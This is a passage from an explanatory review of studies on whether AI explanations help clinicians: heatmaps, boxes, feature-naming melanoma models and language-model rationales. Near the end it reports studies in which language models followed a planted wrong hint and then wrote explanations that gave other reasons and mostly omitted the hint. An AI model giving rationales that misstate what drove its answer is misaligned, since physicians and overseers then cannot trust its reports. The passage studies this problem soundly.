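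The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. According to BiotechHunter's copy of the registration, the heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM and appeared only when the AI scored a disease above 50 out of 100. Clinicians therefore had no heatmap to help them find a disease that the AI had missed by scoring it 50 or lower.

The table gives the clinicians' accuracy in every condition, calculated by adding the reported change to the baseline.

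| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians gained 4.4 points when the standard model came with heatmaps, and about two-thirds of that gain without them. With the biased model, clinicians lost 11.3 points without heatmaps, and adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps did not enable clinicians as a group to detect the bias, although a modest benefit remains possible.

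Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, that the biased model's maps focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model diagnosed pneumonia from a patient's X-ray, and the map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, whose density gives a clue to the patient's age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

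Most of the lost accuracy came from such false alarms. The Hospitalist reports that the biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits how the researchers built the biases, which always raised the predicted likelihood of a disease.

These clinicians would all know that pneumonia occurs in the lungs, not the collarbones, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the result. They may not have understood that the colours were meant to show what had driven the prediction, or they may have noticed the odd location and believed the score anyway. Diagnostic accuracy alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of clinicians might understand such maps better.

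Each clinician also saw only three patients with the biased model. One strange map could be a fluke, but maps that highlight bones in every patient over 80 would be hard to dismiss. People who examine hundreds of cases before a hospital adopts a model can more easily spot this pattern. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Heatmaps may therefore still be useful for testing a model, but the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is good evidence against relying on a busy clinician to find the fault one patient at a time.

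### What the prediction added and what the heatmap added

Most AI mistakes are less systematic than the biases that Jabbour and colleagues built in. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, studied the ordinary errors of a model that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Between October 2021 and February 2022, they recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of whom were still in residency. They asked each to read 25 MRI scans and decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma.

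The AI was a convolutional neural network that graded 22 of the 25 scans correctly (88.0%). The researchers compared 16 ways of making a heatmap and chose SmoothGrad, which scored best on a computational test of how accurately a map reflected the model's decisions. SmoothGrad makes many copies of a scan with slight random noise, measures which points most affect the output in each copy, and averages the results.

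The neurosurgeons gave an answer for each scan before seeing the AI's prediction, again after seeing it, and again after seeing the heatmap. This sequence separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction (p = 0.002), then to 88.5% with the heatmap (p = 0.35). The second increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the neurosurgeons did not do measurably better than the AI alone in either condition.

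The individual decisions are more informative than the averages:

| | Before the AI's prediction | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon and AI both right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Neurosurgeon wrong, AI right | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Neurosurgeon right, AI wrong | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Both wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons adopted the AI's answer in 36 of the 94 cases where only the AI had been right (a RAIR of 38%). They kept their own answer in 42 of the 50 cases where only they had been right (an RSR of 84%). They were better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting right advice, so there was plenty of room for an explanation to help them accept correct predictions.

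The heatmap changed only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. According to the published counts, neurosurgeons accepted a correct prediction they had first rejected in six cases, and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in two. In the other five, they switched away from the AI's answer, three times correctly and twice incorrectly. After seeing the prediction, neurosurgeons shared the AI's mistake in 47 decisions, and the heatmap led to a correction in only three of them.

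These numbers may understate how much a heatmap can help, because the neurosurgeons had already given two answers before seeing it. Jin and colleagues also chose the sample size to detect the effect of the prediction, so they could have missed a small additional benefit from the heatmap. But an unfaithful heatmap probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had picked the most faithful of 16 methods.

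The neurosurgeons' comments suggest a different problem. They wanted to know what the highlighted features were and why they mattered. One wondered whether a highlighted region was central necrosis, the dead tissue in the middle of some aggressive tumours, but the scan showed more necrosis elsewhere that the map had not highlighted. "So anyway, I don't know, it's just confusing," the neurosurgeon said. Others asked why the map highlighted areas outside the tumour. Jin and colleagues suggest adding a written description of the highlighted features.

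A convincing map was not a reliable sign of a correct prediction either. The neurosurgeons rated how closely each map matched their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 10. Jin and colleagues show four cases, chosen to include both plausible and implausible maps. One correct prediction had a map rated 3.1, and one incorrect prediction had a map rated 6.7. The researchers question the official diagnosis in the latter case, so the AI may have been right. Even so, a neurosurgeon who rejected every prediction with an implausible map would have rejected at least one correct prediction.

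Many of the neurosurgeons did not particularly want the maps. Before showing each map, the researchers asked whether the neurosurgeon would like to see it. Of the 35 neurosurgeons, 23 said yes for fewer than 30% of their scans, and seven said yes for more than 70%. They were more likely to want a map when they disagreed with the AI.

The neurosurgeons' average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when the researchers told them how accurate it had been on test scans, before they had seen any heatmaps. Their average trust was no higher after 25 cases with predictions and heatmaps, at 6.6.

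### Boxes compared with typical images

A randomized experiment published in 2024 compared a local explanation with a global one. Between April and September 2022, 220 US physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six of them. The group included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of all participants were residents. The local explanation was a set of boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the AI's suggestion. The global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, which the AI had supposedly found similar to the patient's.

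| | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to better diagnoses than typical images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Across all cases, physicians were right 75.7% of the time with boxes and 70.7% with typical images. Boxes would compare less favorably if they increased over-reliance and the AI was often wrong.

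The AI's advice affected physicians' diagnoses far more than the form of the explanation did. The researchers randomly paired each X-ray with right or wrong advice, so the same image could appear with either. Nearly everyone recognised a dislocated collarbone joint when the AI suggested it (94% with a typical image, 100% with a box). When the AI instead suggested a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, only 30% found the dislocation with a typical image and 13% with a box.

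The researchers also measured what they called simple trust, which combines how fast a physician reached a decision with how closely the decision matched the AI's advice. This is closer to a measure of reliance than of trust. Physicians agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate advice with boxes as clearly more useful, and they were no more confident in their diagnoses, so they may not have been aware that the boxes affected them.

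The AI's advice also came with a confidence level between 65% and 94%. A higher level alone had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnosis. But when the advice was correct, radiologists did better with a box than with a typical image only if the AI's confidence level was below 80%, and the other physicians only if it was 80% or higher.

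This pattern is difficult to interpret. The researchers chose the confidence scores at random, so they were unrelated to whether a suggestion was right. When the score was high, the researchers also drew tighter boxes and picked more textbook-like comparison images. The physicians may have responded to the score, the quality of the explanation, or both.

The experiment's design limits what it can show about explanations in general. No group received the AI's advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether boxes were helpful or typical images were a hindrance. Three radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand, so the boxes were neater than a typical Grad-CAM map and the comparison images did not come from a real search of an archive.

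### When location is enough

Results like these have led some researchers to give up on such explanations. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against explanations produced after a complex model has given its answer, such as Grad-CAM heatmaps. They argue that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would already be understandable and would not need explaining. They conclude that the explanation must be unfaithful, or that nobody can know how faithful it is. They accept that these methods help engineers find faults in a model, but want experts to verify its outputs instead of relying on explanations to build users' trust.

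The argument sets a high standard, since a summary can leave out most of a model's calculations and still be accurate about one of them. But the glioma study partly supports its practical conclusion. Jin and colleagues used the most faithful heatmap they could find, and it still did little to help neurosurgeons recognise the AI's mistakes. A more faithful one would still show a location without giving a reason for the diagnosis.

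Sometimes, however, a physician needs only a location. If she has overlooked a broken rib, she can look at the marked spot and see the break without knowing why the AI suspected it. In the 2024 experiment, physicians who received the correct suggestion of a rib fracture agreed with it 64% of the time when a box showed where it was, and 46% of the time when they saw a typical fracture in another patient. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For a collapsed lung on the right side, which nearly everyone recognised, agreement was 97% with either explanation. Each comparison uses a single X-ray, and the researchers did not test the differences individually, but the pattern is what one would expect if boxes mainly helped physicians find abnormalities.

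Jin and colleagues report that neurosurgeons who complained that heatmaps gave no reasons also said the maps helped locate important features and easily missed lesions. In studies by Matsumoto and colleagues and by Lebovitz and colleagues, marks without reasons were also enough to direct radiologists to spots they could check.

Not all of this should be credited to explanation. In a nodule detector, the mark is both the AI's suggestion and its explanation, so an experimenter cannot remove one and keep the other. Matsumoto and colleagues compared X-rays with and without boxes, so their results combine the effect of being told that something is there with the effect of being shown where. The strongest evidence that heatmaps are of little use comes from studies of classification, where the AI named a disease or a tumour grade. The evidence in their favour comes mostly from detection, where the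 main risk is that the physician misses the abnormality.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They excluded another 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, while their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. This agrees with Jabbour's and Jin's results. In several studies, explanations based on example images or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures.

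That favourable finding for examples seems to contradict the 2024 experiment, in which boxes did better than typical images, but both could hold if the details of an explanation matter more than its type. A hand-drawn box around a fracture is more precise than most heatmaps, and a single textbook image is a poor substitute for several similar patients with different diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues also call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias. Their review is a reason to test example images further, but not yet to prefer them to boxes.

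Marked locations can also mislead. In the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, one radiologist misread more normal X-rays when the images had false boxes. A brighter outline around a hazy patch will not help a physician who has already seen the patch and is deciding between pneumonia and a collapsed lung. She would do better to look for signs that distinguish the two, such as whether the neighbouring parts of the lung have shifted towards the patch.

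## Explanations that name clinical features

Dermatologists have a similar problem with heatmaps, which usually highlight part of a mole they are already looking at. To tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a nevus (an ordinary mole), they examine the mole under magnification for features such as grey patterns, thick branching lines or black dots near the edge. If an AI named the features it had detected and marked where they were, a dermatologist could check for them there.

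In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a model whose explanations name clinical features and tested it with 116 clinicians. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

### Training a model to name features

The researchers started with 3,611 images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and nevi. They told 14 dermatologists the diagnosis for each image and gave them a list of features, ten for melanoma and eight for nevi. They asked the dermatologists to choose the features that supported the diagnosis and outline them on the image.

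A neural network (ResNet50, an older design) then learned to predict the features instead of the diagnosis. Under a fixed rule, the AI diagnosed melanoma if the network detected at least two melanoma features, and nevus otherwise. This system is a concept bottleneck, because the image can affect the diagnosis only through the named features.

Training corrected two kinds of error. One was predicting the wrong features, and the other was basing a feature on the wrong part of the image. To measure the second, the researchers made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each feature and compared it with the dermatologists' outline:

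**Region error** = 1 − 2 × (A × H) ÷ (A + H)

Here A is the heatmap, H is the outlined region and A × H is their overlap. The error is 0 when the two match perfectly and 1 when they do not overlap. The researchers averaged this error over features and images, and gave it ten times the weight of the feature error.

Adding a heatmap after training does not change the model. A 2022 review cited by Chanda and colleagues found 29 studies of explanations for magnified skin images, 27 of which used methods of this kind. Chanda and colleagues argue that such maps encourage confirmation bias. A dermatologist who finds a grey pattern in the highlighted area will assume the model used it, even if the model responded to a pen mark on the skin.

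Training on outlines shifted the network's heatmaps towards the mole. The average heatmap value was 35.9 times higher inside the mole than outside it, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. Accuracy was similar, at 81% for the outline-trained network and 80% for the ordinary one.

The explanation is also faithful in one respect, because the diagnosis follows from the named features. But the network can still rely on the wrong evidence to detect a feature, and it also learns the labelling habits of the dermatologists who trained it. One of the 14 dermatologists had labelled most nevi "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that resembles a melanoma. This became the model's most common explanation for a nevus, and many clinicians in the experiment disagreed with it. Chanda and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained on human features may lose the ability to use patterns that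 people have not noticed.

### The three-phase experiment

The experiment ran from July to December 2022 with 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each participant diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. In the first phase they worked without AI, choosing features from the list and outlining them. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw the features it had detected, with outlines around the most influential regions. About half of the images showed melanomas, and the AI was wrong in about one decision in five.

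| | No AI | AI's diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of the next two rows) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Nevi diagnosed as nevus | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the clinicians would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi the clinicians would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
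| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | | 6.72 | 6.96 |

The AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The explanation added another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Jin and colleagues found much the same with heatmaps of brain tumours, so naming the features did not clearly improve accuracy more than heatmaps did.

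The explanation also seems to have changed the clinicians' diagnoses more than their treatment decisions. Clinicians could answer "nevus" and still choose to remove the mole. With the explanation, they recognised four percentage points more of the melanomas, but they would have removed nearly all of these without it. They also chose to remove slightly more harmless moles with the explanation.

Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. Both increases were statistically clear, but the averages in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point each, or less than 4%. The reported percentages are probably larger because the researchers averaged the percentage change for each image. If trust doubles from 2 to 4 on one image and halves from 4 to 2 on another, the average change is +25%, although average trust is still 3.

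It is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Clinicians agreed with the AI more often when they saw the explanation (79.5% of the time, up from 77.1%). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although the confidence interval for that change ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. Trust was about the same whether the model's confidence in its features was low (6.96) or high (6.95). It depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they did not. Clinicians may have trusted the AI because its diagnosis matched theirs, but trust may also have led them to agree.

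### Measuring shared reasons

Two people can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. Because the clinicians had chosen features in the first phase, before seeing any AI output, the researchers could compare those features with the model's. They used the Sørensen-Dice coefficient:

**Overlap** = 2 × features chosen by both ÷ (features chosen by the clinician + features chosen by the model)

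If a clinician chose three features and the model chose two, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

The model's reasons and a clinician's had an average overlap of 0.27 on a scale that runs to 1. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, which is a generous description of a low score, but the overlap between two clinicians looking at the same mole was about the same (0.28). The overlap was higher when the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus (0.23).

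The researchers expected clinicians to trust the AI more when its reasons matched their own. They looked only at cases where the clinician and the AI gave the same diagnosis, to separate this effect from that of agreeing on the diagnosis. The correlation between overlap in reasons and trust was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust rankings. In the second phase, when clinicians had not yet seen the model's reasons, there was no clear correlation (−0.05), as one would expect.

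The correlation differed by diagnosis. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the strange "melanoma simulator" explanation distorted the correlation for nevi. That is plausible, but even 0.23 is weak. Trust was much higher when physicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, but agreeing on the reasons as well added little.

### False confirmation

Even a weak effect could be harmful if it made a physician more confident in a mistaken diagnosis. Suppose a harmless mole has a grey area and some black dots near its edge. The dermatologist diagnoses melanoma, and the AI gives the same diagnosis and names the same two features. The model learned from dermatologists to associate those features with melanoma, so the same unusual mole can mislead both. The dermatologist may still take the AI's agreement as support from an independent colleague.

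In *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (2025), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues call this danger false confirmation, when an AI supports a physician's mistaken diagnosis. They consider such errors extremely hard to detect, and note that the debate over Kempt and Nagel's second-opinion rule had not dealt with AI that explains its diagnoses.

The melanoma data allow a partial test. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler raised the same concern in a 2024 comment on the study. In a reply, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), who had worked on the study, published counts comparing 109 clinicians' first diagnoses with those they made after seeing the AI's diagnosis and explanation.

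| First diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Decisions | Kept first diagnosis | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 160 | 199 |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 131 | 19 |

With the explanation, clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 55% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right (RAIR). They kept their own diagnosis in 56% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong (RSR). Their RAIR was 53% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, so they accepted ten more correct diagnoses out of 359 with the explanation.

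When the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as the clinician, the clinician kept it in 131 of 150 cases (87%). These false confirmations made up almost a third of the 413 wrong final diagnoses, and there were more than twice as many of them as cases in which a clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis after the AI gave a wrong one (64). RSR does not count false confirmations because the clinician was wrong from the start.

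Clinicians and the AI also tended to be wrong about the same moles. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 100 decisions instead of 150. Wies and colleagues describe the two as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. That prevents the AI from influencing the first diagnosis, but both can still misdiagnose a mole that looks misleading.

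Still, a clinician has some reason to feel more confident when the AI agrees. When the two agreed, their diagnosis was right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the clinicians' first diagnoses. The danger is in the other 15% of cases, where both are wrong and the clinician gets no warning to look again.

The clinicians had already made these 131 mistakes and would probably have repeated many of them without any AI, so the counts do not show that the AI caused them. They changed 13% of the wrong diagnoses they shared with the AI and 7% of the right ones, but some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people do not always give the same answer when they judge a difficult mole twice. Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), analysed 4,905 dermatologist decisions made without AI, with AI and with explanations.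 It also found that dermatologists seldom revised a diagnosis the AI shared, whether or not it was right, and that even the best performers did not reliably notice shared mistakes.

The claim that shared reasons make false confirmation worse remains untested. The correlation between overlap and trust included both right and wrong diagnoses, and Wies and colleagues gave no trust scores for the 150 cases in which both the clinician and the AI were wrong. They also did not report how many of those mistakes clinicians still made when they saw the AI's diagnosis alone. A direct test would compare trust and how often clinicians change their minds in these cases, with and without the explanation, at high and low overlap.

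### A shorter explanation

In a follow-up study between December 2023 and June 2024, the explanation did improve accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

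In the follow-up, the explanation included only the feature the model was most confident about. The earlier version also showed features the model had low confidence in, which Chanda and colleagues think may have confused people. But the follow-up also used a more accurate AI (86.5% on the researchers' main test set), and the dermatologists had less to do because they no longer rated their trust and confidence. Any of these changes could have helped. The two results may not conflict, because a true gain of about two percentage points would fit both. Some of the gain may also have come from seeing the images again, since the explanation came last in both studies.

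In the newer model, the diagnosis no longer had to follow from the named feature, which had been part of what made the explanation faithful. The researchers had added a separate output for the diagnosis so that the model could learn from images without outlines, although the feature and the diagnosis still came from the same network. A dermatologist might therefore see "grey patterns" beside a diagnosis of melanoma that depended mainly on something else.

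The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements, using webcams for 51 of them and a dedicated eye tracker for 25. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

| | AI's diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 fixations | 16.7 fixations |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the AI | 19.6 fixations | 22.7 fixations |

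Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the AI. This suggests that they examined those cases more thoroughly, though difficult moles could cause both disagreement and longer inspection. It also fits the worry about false confirmation, since dermatologists who made the same mistake as the AI would agree with it and inspect the mole less. Fixations rose slightly with the explanation, which gave dermatologists more to look at. When the AI was wrong, however, fixations did not differ significantly with and without the explanation, so there was no sign that it prompted a closer look at the AI's mistakes.

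### When more detail makes things worse

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) varied the amount of detail in AI explanations. Twenty-eight clinicians, including 17 radiologists and five oncologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. The AI combined two neural networks trained on 780 ultrasound images and was 81% accurate. The clinicians diagnosed ten images without AI and then ten at each of four levels of detail. None of the levels named a clinical feature, so the experiment tested the effect of the amount of information, not of naming features.

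The averages below come from the study's statistical model. Trust and ease of understanding are on five-point scales.

| What the AI showed | Clinicians' accuracy | Trust | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| Diagnosis and the probability of each category | 74.1% | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| The same, plus the tumour's estimated location | 66.3% | 3.09 | 3.07 |
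| The same, with high- and low-confidence areas for the location | 66.8% | 2.89 | 2.72 |

The clinicians were more accurate with AI than without it at every level, but adding the location lowered their accuracy by about seven percentage points. Trust did not change measurably from the first level. At the most detailed level, clinicians found the AI harder to understand, took longer to decide and agreed with it less. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest version was the best of the four.

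Agreeing less often with an AI that is usually right would reduce accuracy, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy at the fourth level. It cannot explain the drop at the third level, where agreement did not fall. Everyone went through the levels in the same order, so tiredness or harder images in the later sets could also have contributed. The researchers did not record a first diagnosis before each AI suggestion, so they could not calculate RAIR or RSR.

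Detail probably has a drawback, though, because every added feature or outline is another claim that can be wrong. If an explanation names four features and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, all four will be right only 41% of the time. A physician who notices an error may then reject a correct diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused some of the 58 cases in which clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's.

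Visual explanations can also obscure the evidence. While designing their first model, Chanda and colleagues consulted two dermatologists, who complained that coloured heatmaps hid the mole and forced them to switch between two images. The researchers used thin outlines instead. They tried darkening the image outside the outline, but the dermatologists found that this made the area harder to assess.

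A named feature, like a mark on a scan, gives a physician new evidence only if she has overlooked it. Otherwise it mostly reassures her. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a clinical product should let users choose how much of the explanation to display, which would spare them unneeded detail. But physicians may be least likely to open an explanation when the AI agrees with them, and in 150 cases in the melanoma experiment, the physician and the AI agreed and were both wrong.

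## Written reasoning and cited sources from language models

A language model can explain its reasoning in full sentences, which a physician can check in a way that she cannot check the colours of a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass around the eye, many masses in her liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormal vertebrae. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its diagnosis step by step, and it correctly suggested a melanoma of the eye that had spread.

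The claims in the model's explanation need different kinds of checking. A physician can confirm the liver masses on the scan. She may already know that melanoma of the eye can spread to other organs, or she can look it up. One heading is "Pathological Confirmation", but if she checked the case description, she would find no tissue result to support it.

A physician could check every sentence of a model's explanation and still not know what produced the diagnosis. A language model writes its text in order, so when the diagnosis comes first, the reasons written after it cannot have led to it, though they may reflect the same processing inside the model. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer (a "chain of thought"), which allows the text to influence the answer. But as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out, the user often sees only a summary of that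 text, sometimes written by a smaller model.

### Testing whether the stated reasons mattered

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a checklist cannot show whether a rationale is faithful, because a model can give complete and correct reasons that did not cause its answer. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something in the question and see whether the answer changes.

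In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again.

**Causal faithfulness score** = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ all cited concepts

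In one question, a newborn girl had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart, and her mother had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and cited five concepts. It changed its answer when the researchers deleted the heart defect, but not when they deleted the jaw and palate findings or the mother's substance use. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 0.6. The average across all models and questions was 0.233.

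That average probably understates how faithful the explanations are, because a reason can matter without being indispensable. A physician who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a white patch on the X-ray would probably make the same diagnosis without the cough. This may also explain why correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), since easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, and deleting one changes little. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that the models reached many correct answers by shortcuts and justified them afterwards.

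The test can also err in the other direction, because an uncertain model may change its answer after any edit. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one of three rewordings that kept all the clinical details.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Blacking out the part of the question behind one reasoning step changed only about 10% of answers, a result open to the same objection. Stronger evidence came from another test, which added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Without the hint, the models had answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly. With it, GPT-5 chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other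 two almost never did. Most of these explanations therefore gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had produced.

A physician who writes "I think this is lupus" in her question also gives the model a hint, though a weaker one. If the model agrees and supplies medical reasons, she may take its answer as an independent second opinion, even though her own suspicion may have influenced it. She can reduce that risk by not mentioning the diagnosis she suspects.

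Asking a second model is another way to look for confirmation. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. They warn that two models may agree on an answer without corroborating each other's reasons. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. Some of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore come from differences in wording or in which valid reasons each model happened to list.

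An unfaithful rationale can still point to real evidence, such as the woman's liver masses. Faithfulness matters more if the physician uses the rationale to decide how much to trust the model, because a sound argument that did not contribute to the answer is a poor guide to how the model will perform on the next patient.

Some evidence suggests that a poor rationale can at least warn of a wrong diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses and written reasoning of ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 3,033 combinations of case and model. The two scores were closely correlated (0.85). But reasoning scored well only if it closely matched that of an expert panel, so an argument for a wrong diagnosis was unlikely to score well. Physicians at work have no expert answer to compare the rationale with, and experiments with physicians are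 needed to test whether they can spot a poor rationale without one.

### Does step-by-step reasoning expose errors?

Spitzer and colleagues ran such an experiment online in November and December 2025. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing each answer instead of choosing from a list. The cases came from a series of image quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

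The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, and a third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The GPT-4 version was from early 2024 and was already old when the experiment began.

| | No AI | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
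|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the advice | | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases in which GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points | | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |

The 12.2-point gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), but the other two gains could have been due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). However, the bare diagnosis usually came with other text, often a restatement of the case and, for the woman with the eye tumour, a brief justification. The 7.2-point gap is therefore partly a difference between long and short explanations.

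When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. These nearly equal rates conflict with Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, which should have led them to follow wrong advice less often.

Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). Overlooking the faulty reasoning did no harm in these cases, but it suggests that the radiologists were not judging the advice mainly by the quality of its reasoning.

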